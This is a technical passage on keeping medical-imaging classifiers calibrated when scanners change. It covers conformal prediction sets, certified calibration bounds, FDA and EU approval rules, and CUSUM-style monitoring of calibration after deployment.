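5. Put every label whose score is at or below the threshold into the prediction set.

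If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, each set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A mammogram with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 for the four density classes gets a set of two labels.

The proof needs only one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that the 99 labelled cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent cases from the same scanner and the same patient population satisfy it. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label if that rank is 90 or lower, which happens with 90% probability. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

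Prediction sets are useless when the labelled sample is too small for the coverage target. With eight labelled cases and a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so every set must contain all the labels. A 90% target needs at least 9 cases, a 95% target 19 and a 99.9% target 999.

*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes explicit that the 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples a laboratory might have drawn. A laboratory has only one sample, and the threshold computed from it may be too low or too high. If the scores have no ties, the laboratory's actual coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, where $n$ is the number of labelled cases and $k$ is the rank of the threshold.

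| Labelled cases | Rank of the threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 99 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.90 | 0.01 | below 0.1% |

A laboratory that wants more certainty can choose a higher rank, but the prediction sets will be larger. With 99 cases, using the 95th smallest score gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration samples. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) calls this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct".

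### What a new scanner does to coverage

A new scanner breaks exchangeability if its images produce different scores. To meet a 90% target on the old scanner, the prediction sets in the one-feature pneumonia model include every label with a probability of at least 36%. Patients with readings between −0.28 and 0.28 get both labels, and everyone else gets one. The next table shows what happens on a new scanner if the hospital keeps this threshold, and how large the sets become if it computes a new threshold. The table assumes a very large calibration sample.

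| New device | Coverage, old threshold | Labels per set, old threshold | Labels per set, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Adds 1 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.36 |
| Multiplies by 2 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Multiplies by 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
| Adds noise of variance 1 | 0.82 | 1.12 | 1.35 |

With the scanner that adds 1, the sets still cover 99% of the sick patients but only 61% of the healthy ones. The average set size hardly changes, so staff who monitor only the sets would not notice the problem.

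The best real evidence again comes from paired scans. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) scanned 449 prostate biopsy slides on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu machine. They trained a cancer detector on 2,152 other slides from the Aperio scanner. Its prediction sets had the promised coverage on the Aperio scans, but on the Hamamatsu scans they missed the true label more often than allowed at every coverage target. The researchers plot the shortfall without giving a number. Because both sets of scans came from the same slides, the scanner is the only plausible cause.

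They also estimated how many slides a laboratory would need to detect the change with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The estimate was 49 slides when only the scanner was new, and 10 and 12 for two hospitals where the laboratory was new as well.

On the original scanners, the detector made one error in 794 biopsies at a coverage target of 99.9%, compared with 14 errors without prediction sets. But it gave both labels, "benign" and "cancer", to 22% of the biopsies, which a pathologist would then have to read. This good result doesn't prove 99.9% coverage, because Olsson and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class using 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies, and the standard formula needs 999 of each.

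Other experiments changed the hospital as well as the equipment. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks on lymph-node slides from three Dutch hospitals and computed the thresholds on 1,000 image patches. Coverage met the target on new patches from the same hospitals but fell short on patches from two other hospitals.

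Retinal photographs gave a larger failure. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 on an Indian collection, APTOS, and computed the thresholds on 366 held-out images. They compared several ways of building the sets. *Adaptive prediction sets* (APS) add labels in order of probability until the total reaches the threshold. Their own ordinal method starts from the most likely grade and adds only neighbouring grades, so a set can't contain grades 1 and 3 without grade 2. Coverage was close to the target on other APTOS images. On Messidor-2, a collection from elsewhere, it was much lower:

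| Coverage target | APS | Ordinal method |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 68% |
| 95% | 71% | 74% |

### Calibrating again on the new device

The safest repair is to compute a new threshold from labelled cases recorded on the new device. Exchangeability then has to hold only between those cases and later ones from the same device, so it doesn't matter how different the old scanner was. When Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 patches from the two new hospitals, coverage returned to the target.

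*Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) explains the trade-off in adding old labelled cases to a small new sample. Using only the new data gives a guarantee that holds for any sample size. Adding relevant old cases may make the prediction sets smaller, but the guarantee then holds only if the assumption about the shift is true, and only approximately, with an error that vanishes as the samples grow.

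A new threshold restores coverage but doesn't correct the probabilities. After the scanner adds 1 to every reading, the new threshold gives both labels to 36% of patients, compared with 14% on the old scanner. If the hospital subtracts 2 from the log-odds before computing the threshold, the share returns to 14%. The hospital must use different cases for the two steps, because the proof requires a score that doesn't depend on the calibration labels. A laboratory with 131 labelled images could fit a temperature and bias on 32 of them and compute the threshold from the other 99.

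Zhou and colleagues replace the simple correction with a small *audit model*, trained on part of the new labelled sample to predict whether the old model's answer is right. If the old model predicts pneumonia and the audit model gives that answer a 70% chance of being correct, the new probabilities are 70% for pneumonia and 30% for no pneumonia. They set the threshold using the remaining labelled cases, so average coverage holds even if the audit model is bad. A good audit model makes the prediction sets larger where the old model tends to fail.

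The same approach works for measurements. *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples* (2026) starts from a range that should contain the middle 95% of healthy people, then adjusts the lower and upper limits separately using calibration cases from the new sample. This suits a scanner that shifts every measurement, because one limit can move outwards while the other moves inwards. Each limit should exclude only 2.5% of people, so the adjustment needs at least 39 calibration cases.

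### Coverage for each device and class

Average coverage can hide a group whose sets are often wrong. Suppose a hospital makes equal use of two pneumonia scanners, the old one and the one that adds 1, and computes one threshold from a pooled sample. Overall coverage is the promised 90%, but it is 94% on the old scanner and 86% on the new one, and only 72% for healthy patients on the new one. The hospital therefore needs a separate threshold for each device.

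Coverage also needs checking within each class. In an experiment on photographs of seven skin conditions, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the sets met the overall target but covered harmless moles too often and all the other conditions, including melanoma, too rarely. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, a network's APS sets covered only 75% of the severe cases in IDRiD, another Indian collection, at a target of 95%. The ordinal method raised this to 94.5% and increased the average set size only from 2.89 to 3.03 of the five grades, but no theorem guarantees that coverage on new equipment.

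*Mondrian* conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each class, using only labelled cases of that class. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) notes that such thresholds are robust to a change in prevalence, because each class keeps its coverage however common it becomes. They can also correct for an offset. If the hospital computes separate thresholds for sick and healthy patients on the scanner that adds 1, both groups have 90% coverage and the average set size returns to 1.14.

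The number of labels needed grows quickly, however. Four scanners and five cell types make 20 combinations, which require 1,980 labels at 99 cases each. If the rarest type makes up 1% of the cells, a laboratory must look through about 9,900 cells from each scanner to find 99 of that type. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that anyone with that many labels should consider using them to improve the classifier instead.

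*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a more flexible method that guarantees coverage under every covariate shift in a family chosen beforehand. The family could include a shift towards older patients, for example. The guarantee doesn't extend to a new scanner that changes the relationship between images and labels.

Zhou and colleagues group cases by the audit model's estimate of how likely the old model is to be right. If the estimates were perfect, every group would get the target coverage. Otherwise, the guarantee for a group falls by at most $(1+\alpha)$ times the share of all cases placed in the wrong group, divided by the group's own share of cases, where $\alpha$ is the allowed miss rate. For example, if the target is 90%, the group contains 20% of cases, and 2% of all cases are in the wrong group, the guarantee falls from 90% to $0.90-1.1\times0.02/0.20=0.79$,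 or 79%.

Sets with only one label can also be right less than 90% of the time, though a doctor might assume otherwise. In the pneumonia model, 86% of patients get a single label on the old scanner, and all the errors are in this group, so single labels are right only 88% of the time. On the scanner that adds 1, with the old threshold, they are right 77% of the time. With two classes, coverage is also a poor measure of usefulness. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two systems with 90% coverage. One gives a single correct label to 80% of patients and both labels to 10%, while the other gives both labels to 90% and never gives a single correct label.

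### Reusing source labels

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to avoid labelling new cases. It assumes covariate shift and gives each source score $s_i$ the density ratio $w(x_i)$ as a weight, as importance weighting does. For a new image $x$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q}w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x)}\ge 0.90$$

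According to *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025), this requires knowing the density ratios or estimating them precisely. If the two devices produce very different images, the method fails safely. Suppose a classifier gives the new image a 99.9% probability of coming from the new device and each of 99 source images a probability of 0.1%. The new image then has a weight of 999, and the source images have a combined weight of about 0.1. No threshold satisfies the condition, so the set contains every label.

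Weighting by density ratios is less safe when the covariate shift assumption is false. For the pneumonia scanner that adds 1 to each reading, weighting with the exact ratios lowers coverage from 80% to 78%. The shifted readings make patients look easier to classify than they are, so the method chooses a slightly stricter threshold.

Weighting also did not help in a test on pancreatic tumours, although that test changed the patient cohort and not the scanner. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026), the weighted and unweighted prediction sets both had a coverage of 0.847, below the target of 0.95.

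Barber and colleagues later derived a bound that allows any difference between the cases. The user gives each labelled case a fixed weight in advance, and for a 90% target the coverage is at least

$$0.90-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_i$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the case's share of the total weight and $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the scores before and after swapping case $i$ with the new one. If half the weight is on source cases with a distance of 0.8 and the rest is on cases from the new device, the guarantee is $0.90-0.5\times0.8=0.50$. Putting all the weight on the new device restores the 90%. The bound doesn't tell the laboratory how large the distances are, so its main practical lesson is to give old-device cases little weight.

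### Adapting the threshold over time

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the target after each case. If $\alpha$ is the desired miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate used for case $t$, then

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.10$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance if one set in ten misses.

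Argüello Ron and colleagues tested this method on their terrain classifier for rescue robots, which chooses among five labels. They used the simulated images for calibration and the real photographs for testing.

| Coverage target | Split and weighted methods: coverage, labels per set | Adaptive method: coverage, labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100%, 5.0 | 95.7%, 4.2 |
| 90% | 100%, 5.0 | 90.7%, 3.5 |
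| 80% | 100%, 5.0 | 80.6%, 2.5 |

The split and weighted methods included every label because the classifier gives nearly all its probability to one label. APS adds probabilities until it reaches the true label, and this total was practically 1 for 87% of the calibration cases, so the threshold was also 1. The sets also included every label on simulated test images, so the change to a real camera did not cause the problem. Applying a temperature of 12 before building the sets spread the probabilities out. With a 90% target, coverage was 93% on the photographs but only 86% on the simulated images, with about four labels per set on both.

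The adaptive method achieved its targets, but sets that average 3.5 of the five labels don't help a robot much. The method also needs the true label after every prediction, which a hospital waiting months for biopsies can't provide. Its guarantee requires no assumption about the device, but it covers only the long-run average miss rate. With the settings above, the miss rate over $T$ cases is within $91/T$ of 10%, so it could be off by about 9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and about 1 point after 10,000. The sets could still miss most examples of one class if they cover the others often enough.

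### The simplest certified bound

A certified bound needs no labels from the new device, but someone has to state how different the device can be. The simplest one uses the total variation distance, which limits the change in any average loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, just as it limits the change in accuracy. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the joint distributions of images and labels on the two devices. The average of such a loss is the area under the curve of $P(\ell>t)$, so

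$$E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell]=\int_0^1\bigl[Q(\ell>t)-P(\ell>t)\bigr]\,dt\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The probability of any event, such as a model error, can differ between the source device and the new one by at most the total variation distance between their data distributions. If a model has a 5% error rate on the source device and the distance is 0.10, its error rate on the new device is at most 15%. The same limit applies to the share of prediction sets that miss the true label. ECE with fixed groups can change by at most twice the distance, because the difference between correctness and confidence can range from −1 to 1.

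For most real changes of equipment, the distance is far too large for the bound to be useful. If a classifier can identify the device with an accuracy of 0.99, the distance is at least $2\times0.99-1=0.98$. The limit on the error rate is then at least $0.05+0.98=1.03$, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The bound would also be uninformative for the blood-cell collections, because they were even easier to tell apart.

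Even a moderate distance gives a loose bound. When the pneumonia scanner adds 1 to every reading, the distance is 0.38. The bound allows an error rate of up to 54%, but the true rate is 26%.

The bound is more useful for ruling out explanations. The mix of disease grades in Messidor-2 differs from that in the APTOS training images by a total variation distance of 0.15. If the calibration images had the same mix as the training images, and the photographs of each grade looked the same in both collections, coverage could have fallen by at most 15 percentage points. With APS, it fell from about 90% to 63%, so the photographs or the grading must have differed too.

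### Worst cases within a ball of distributions

Other certificates choose a different distance and find the worst result for any distribution within a given distance of the source. Mathematicians call such a collection of distributions a ball. For the *Hellinger distance*, let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the two distributions and

$$c=\int\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,dz$$

their overlap, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones. The squared Hellinger distance is $1-c$. If the source error rate is $e$, the highest possible error rate for an overlap of at least $c$ is

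$$\sin^2\!\bigl(\arcsin\sqrt e+\arccos c\bigr)$$

or 100% once the sum of the angles exceeds 90 degrees. This bound is sharper than total variation when errors are rare and the shift is small. Suppose the new device moves the mean of one normally distributed feature by half a standard deviation. For a source error rate of 1%, total variation limits the new rate to 21% and the Hellinger distance limits it to 12%. For a source rate of 5%, the limits are 25% and 21%.

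Using a different distance measure doesn't help if the device is easy to recognise from its images. A total variation distance of 0.98 means an overlap (Bhattacharyya coefficient) of at most 0.20, and a model with 5% error on the source device could then be wrong on every image from the new one. A Hellinger bound is useful for an acquisition shift only if the images from the two devices overlap considerably.

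The *Wasserstein distance* avoids this problem by measuring how far images have to move. It is the smallest average change that turns one collection of images into the other. Suppose a new scanner adds a single faint dot to every image. A classifier could then identify the scanner perfectly, so the total variation distance is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is tiny. If the loss can rise by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the image, and the labels stay the same,

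$$E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell]\le L\,W(P,Q)$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. A small physical change fits this assumption well, but the size of $L$ is a serious obstacle. Making a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels 1% brighter changes 150,528 values by 0.01 each, which is a Euclidean distance of $0.01\times\sqrt{150528}\approx3.9$. The bound is useful only if $L$ is well below 0.26, and ordinary networks can be much more sensitive than that.

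Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, show how sensitive calibration is to small changes in an image. They altered photographs so that a network's predictions stayed the same but its confidence changed. Changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.037 to 0.472. A new scanner would be very unlikely to produce the worst possible change for each image, but a certificate has to allow for it.

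### Smoothing over brightness or blur

A certificate can cover larger changes if it considers only one kind. To certify a model against changes in brightness, the developer adds a random amount to the brightness of each image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and averages the network's probabilities over many such copies. If the average probability of a class is $\bar p$, a further brightness change of $b$ keeps it between

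$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p)-\frac{|b|}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p)+\frac{|b|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.2$, an average probability of 95% stays between 87% and 98% for any brightness change up to 0.1, or about 25 of 255 grey levels. The number of pixels no longer matters because one number describes the whole change.

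The proof assumes that the new device changes nothing else. A different lamp might nearly meet this assumption, but a new scanner usually alters sharpness, noise and colour as well. Very bright pixels are also a problem because a sensor can't record values above its maximum, so the change is no longer the same across the image.

Blur needs a different kind of random variation. Two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one Gaussian blur whose variance is the sum of theirs, so the developer can average over random amounts of blur. The variance can't be drawn from a normal distribution, because it can't be negative. A certificate for extra blur also doesn't help with a new scanner that produces sharper images.

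### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues extended certificates from single predictions to calibration. Their method adds random noise to the individual pixels and averages the results, which gives two guarantees for an image. The predicted class stays the same for every change up to a Euclidean radius $R$, and the confidence stays between a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$. The worst Brier score, counting only the predicted class, occurs if every correct prediction has its lowest confidence and every wrong one its highest:

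$$\frac1N\left[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\right]$$

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to each of 100 images and is right on 90 of them. Its Brier score is 0.09. If each confidence can move to any value between 0.80 and 0.95 when the device changes, the new Brier score is at most 0.126.

The worst ECE is harder to find because it depends on how the predictions are grouped. If all 100 stay in one group, the ECE is highest when every confidence drops to 0.80, which gives 0.10. But if a group boundary lies at 0.90, the confidences of the correct predictions can drop to 0.80 while those of the wrong ones rise to 0.95. The two groups then have gaps of 0.20 and 0.95, and the ECE is $0.9\times0.20+0.1\times0.95=0.275$.

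Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination and call the result the *approximate certified calibration error*. The search can miss the true maximum, so, unlike their bound on the Brier score, this figure is not a proven limit. In some of their tests, a different search method gave values about 0.2 lower.

The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. They trained networks to withstand deliberate changes, then trained some of the networks further on changes chosen to harm calibration. The second column expresses each radius as a uniform change in pixel brightness.

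| Radius | Same change in every pixel, in grey levels of 255 | Accuracy certified at this radius | Worst ECE found | Worst ECE found after calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 4.6 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

A different white balance or lamp can easily change an image by more than five grey levels, so a typical equipment change exceeds even the largest radius here. At that radius, the calibration figures are already too high to be useful. They also exclude every image whose predicted class might change, which on a new device could be many of the difficult ones.

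Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, brought the idea to medical images. Their method needs no retraining or noisy copies. For each group of predictions with similar confidence, they limit the calibration gap under changes of radius $R$ to

$$\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_k-\mathrm{conf}_k\bigr|+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}}+L_kR$$

The first term is the gap measured on $m_k$ labelled images. The second allows for chance, with $\alpha$ set to 0.05. The third allows for changes in confidence, where $L_k$ is the steepest slope of the confidence among the group's images. With 50 images in a group, the second term alone is 0.19.

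The bound was tested on 11 sets of medical images with a radius of 0.1. On the eight sets whose test images resembled the calibration images, it held for 90% to 99% of the groups with vision transformers, a common type of network. But it was loose, differing from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for the two smaller transformers.

At least two things could explain the bound's failures. Fillioux and colleagues measure the slope only at the original image, but it may be steeper nearby. Their chance term also doesn't account for predictions that change class. A tiny change to an image with a confidence of 51% may flip its label, which alters the accuracy but barely changes the confidence. Emde and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only images whose predicted class can't change within the radius.

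On three sets of organ scans whose test images differed from the calibration images, the bound held less often. With ResNet-18, an older type of network, it held for only 23% to 57% of the groups. For a new scanner, this matters more than the size of the radius, because the calibration images would come from the old scanner. The radius of 0.1 is also tiny. Even in a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, it equals changing every pixel by less than one of 255 grey levels.

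A laboratory can avoid assumptions about the shift by certifying calibration with labelled images from the new device. This is feasible for a single group of predictions. In the earlier example of 200 images, the model was right on 80 of the 100 images to which it assigned 95% confidence, a gap of 0.15. The chance term for 100 images is 0.14, so the true gap lies between about 0.01 and 0.29 with 95% certainty. Certifying calibration at every confidence level is much harder. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about ten million samples to bound the calibration error to within about 0.02, and describes its method as the best available with a certified guarantee in its setting. By contrast, a laboratory can guarantee average coverage if it can label 99 images.

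## Approving a model for new equipment and monitoring it afterwards

US and European rules require manufacturers of medical AI to show that their software is safe and works as intended, and manufacturers may have to show this again to support a new scanner. The rules set no limit on a model's ECE and don't require prediction sets or certified bounds.

### US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, so its term "device" covers the classifier as well as the scanner. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness, which can include adding support for another make of scanner.

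A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get approval for future changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the software. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. Its recommendations are not binding, but a 2022 law provides the legal basis for the plans themselves.

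The FDA's December 2024 text lists "different makes, models, or versions" of an imaging system among the changes that a plan may cover. The first of the plan's three parts describes each change, the second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce it, and the third weighs the benefits and risks. The second part must include acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites.

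The FDA leaves it to the manufacturer to propose the criteria, so a manufacturer could include a limit on calibration error. For example, it might promise to support a new scanner only if the calibration slope on 400 local cases is between 0.7 and 1.4. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer must keep to that limit. If a scanner fails the test, the manufacturer can decline to support it, which the FDA doesn't count as a breach. Supporting the scanner anyway would probably require a new submission, and selling software that departs from its plan can lead to seizure or an injunction.

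A plan must also state whether a change will be the same for every customer or will vary between sites. Using a separate calibration temperature for each scanner is a change that would vary between sites, so the plan would have to explain which local conditions justify it. The manufacturer should tell users what has changed and how the software now performs, for example through a version history.

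A second document, the FDA's January 2025 guidance on managing AI software over its whole life, covers calibration directly but is only a draft. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers for "an explanation of any calibration of the model output" but sets no pass mark. The FDA also asks which calibration procedures users must carry out regularly, but there "calibration" means upkeep of the product.

The draft would also require a list of compatible input devices, a description of the equipment that recorded the training and test data, and separate results for relevant subgroups, which can include types of equipment. It warns that a model can learn features specific to one scanner, especially if all the diseased cases come from the same instrument. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, below the agency's main priorities. *FDA AI-Enabled Device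 Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026.

US policy on monitoring performance after sale is unsettled. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, the FDA's commissioner announced in January 2026 that he planned a less restrictive framework for AI, with more emphasis on monitoring after sale. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on monitoring medical products that use generative AI. Neither step requires manufacturers to track calibration.

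### European rules and road vehicles

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The manufacturer must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used, and must collect and analyse data on how it performs in use. The Act does not specify the appropriate level or require ECE or any other calibration measure. A manufacturer could therefore declare an AUC without reporting how reliable the system's probabilities are.

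These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017), which already applies, requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and requires manufacturers to monitor them after sale. If a product has to work with other equipment, the instructions must identify equipment that is safe to use with it. This gives a hospital grounds to ask whether a new scanner is covered, but the regulation doesn't set a limit on calibration error either.

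Road vehicles have separate standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a sensor or algorithm performs too poorly for the situation even though nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in vehicles. Both rely on the manufacturer to analyse the risks and justify its own tests, and neither sets a maximum ECE for a new camera or lidar.

### What clearance documents disclose

Public documents often name the compatible equipment. The FDA's 2021 decision summary for Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer on biopsy slides, specifies the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner. Other products are compatible with a range of machines. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026) describes UltraSight, which guides users as they record images of the heart. The FDA first cleared it in 2023, then cleared it for more handheld, laptop and cart-based machines in December 2025.

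Results for each vendor are harder to find, and calibration results are harder still to find. Kumar and Blaivas list products for 16 clinical uses with the main evidence for each, which includes AUCs, accuracies, measurement errors and the share of usable images, but no calibration results. Their table is a summary, so calibration results could still exist elsewhere, such as in the full clearance documents. They also report that models often lose several percentage points of AUC on another manufacturer's images, which makes a single pooled AUC weak evidence of performance on any one machine.

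A buyer should ask the manufacturer for the number of test cases, the AUC and a reliability diagram for the exact scanner model and firmware. If the product has a change control plan, the buyer can start with its public summary. The FDA recommends that the summary describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance the software must reach.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Passing a test at installation does not guarantee that a model stays calibrated. The obvious way to check is to repeat the test every week, but an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm risk will soon raise a false alarm. If the model stays perfectly calibrated, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

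$$1-0.95^{52}\approx0.93$$

and the hospital should expect two or three. Testing all the data collected so far doesn't solve the problem. Successive tests then share most of their cases, so false alarms come more slowly, but one is still certain eventually.

The hospital would do better to add up the evidence from week to week and set a limit that allows for repeated testing. It could instead keep the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5% by lowering the risk for each weekly test to about 0.1%, but each test would use only one week's cases and could easily miss a small, lasting error.

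One way is to compare two explanations for every labelled case. Let $p$ be the model's confidence, and let $g$ be what the confidence should have been if the model had become miscalibrated in a particular way. The case then contributes

$$W=\begin{cases}\log(g/p) & \text{if the answer was right}\\[2pt] \log\dfrac{1-g}{1-p} & \text{if it was wrong}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the hospital wants to detect overconfidence that would need a temperature of 2 to correct. A confidence of 95% should then have been 81%. Each right answer given with 95% confidence lowers the sum by 0.16, and each wrong one raises it by 1.32. The sum therefore falls by an average of 0.08 per case at the first hospital in the opening example, where 5% of these answers are wrong, and rises by an average of 0.14 per case at the second, where 20% are wrong.

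A *sequential test* raises an alarm when this sum reaches $\log 20\approx3.0$. If the model is calibrated, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the hospital checks the sum. At the second hospital, the alarm would come after about 25 cases on average, so the test is useful just after a scanner has been installed.

The sum takes much longer to reach 3.0 if the problem starts later. After 500 well-calibrated cases, the sum would have fallen to about −41. If the second hospital's error rate began then, it would take more than 300 further cases.

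### A control chart for calibration

A *cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart* solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+W_t)$$

A long period of good calibration therefore cannot offset a later problem and hide it. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) adapted the chart to monitor calibration. Their method, first released in October 2025, needs only the model's probabilities and the true outcomes, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product without access to the model's internals.

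Their version is for models with two classes. It compares the model's probability $p$ of one class with

$$g=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

This is Platt scaling with slope $\gamma$ and bias $\log\delta$. For instance, with $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=1/2$, the chart tests for overconfidence that a temperature of 2 would correct. The user has to choose both values in advance but can run several charts at once to test for different errors.

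The chart's limit changes over time because some cases are more informative than others. At each step, a computer simulates thousands of possible outcomes, assuming the model's current probabilities are correct. It sets the limit so that only a small share $\alpha$ of the simulated sums exceed it, then discards those sums before the next step. With $\alpha=0.005$, a calibrated model should cause a false alarm about once every 200 steps.

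Franck and colleagues checked this in simulations. In the uncalibrated runs, either the odds or the slope was wrong by a factor of two. The table gives the average number of steps until an alarm.

| Simulated model | One case per step | Three cases per step |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 225–234 | 207–212 |
| Uncalibrated | 28–43 | 16–20 |

With three cases per step, the chart needed fewer steps but more cases in total, about 49 to 59. Detection may take longer on a real scanner, because the researchers set each chart to detect exactly the error they had introduced. They also spread the simulated probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, whereas many networks give most images a probability close to 0 or 1.

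They also tested the chart on an image classifier. They trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 photographs, leaving out aeroplanes and birds, and recalibrated it on 2,500 images. The chart raised no alarm while monitoring 3,500 images of the kinds used in training. From image 3,501 onwards, half of the images showed aeroplanes or birds. The chart raised an alarm at image 3,533, after 33 images from the new mix, even though its limit allowed a false alarm just once in 100,000 images.

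Two of the four charts run on the same images never detected the problem because they were set up to detect errors in the opposite direction. A hospital that does not know whether a new scanner will raise or lower the model's probabilities should run charts in both directions, though every extra chart adds false alarms.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment changed the objects, not the camera. The unfamiliar images also arrived all at once and in large numbers, and their labels were available immediately. An ageing X-ray tube would change the images much more gradually, so an alarm could take far longer to go off.

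When the chart signals, Franck and colleagues recommend finding the cause before recalibrating. The cause could be a new model version, new conditions or a new kind of case. If the scanner has a fault that an engineer should repair, recalibrating by temperature scaling might hide it.

### Delayed labels and silent updates

A chart can use a case only once its label is known. If biopsy results take six weeks, the earliest possible alarm comes six weeks after the problem begins. Tests that detect a shift without labels can warn earlier, but they cannot show whether calibration has worsened.

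Delayed outcomes can also bias the chart. In breast screening, a biopsy can confirm a cancer within weeks, but confirming that a woman with a clear mammogram had no cancer may take a year or more. If the hospital enters results as they arrive, the first ones will include far too many cancers, and the model will seem to underestimate the risk. The hospital should instead choose a random sample of each week's cases when it records them, and add that sample to the chart only when all its labels are complete. If final outcomes take too long, two radiologists can label the sample within days. Their labels are less certain, so the hospital should keep a second chart based on the final outcomes.

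The FDA notes in its lifecycle draft that users may not notice changes in the systems that supply a model's input. The effect can be serious, as when a software upgrade roughly tripled the recall rate in a UK mammography programme.

Most medical images are stored in the DICOM format, whose header has fields for the device's manufacturer, model, serial number and software version. A simple program can read these fields for every image and send an alert when one changes. The program will miss some changes, because an engineer may alter a setting without changing the version number.

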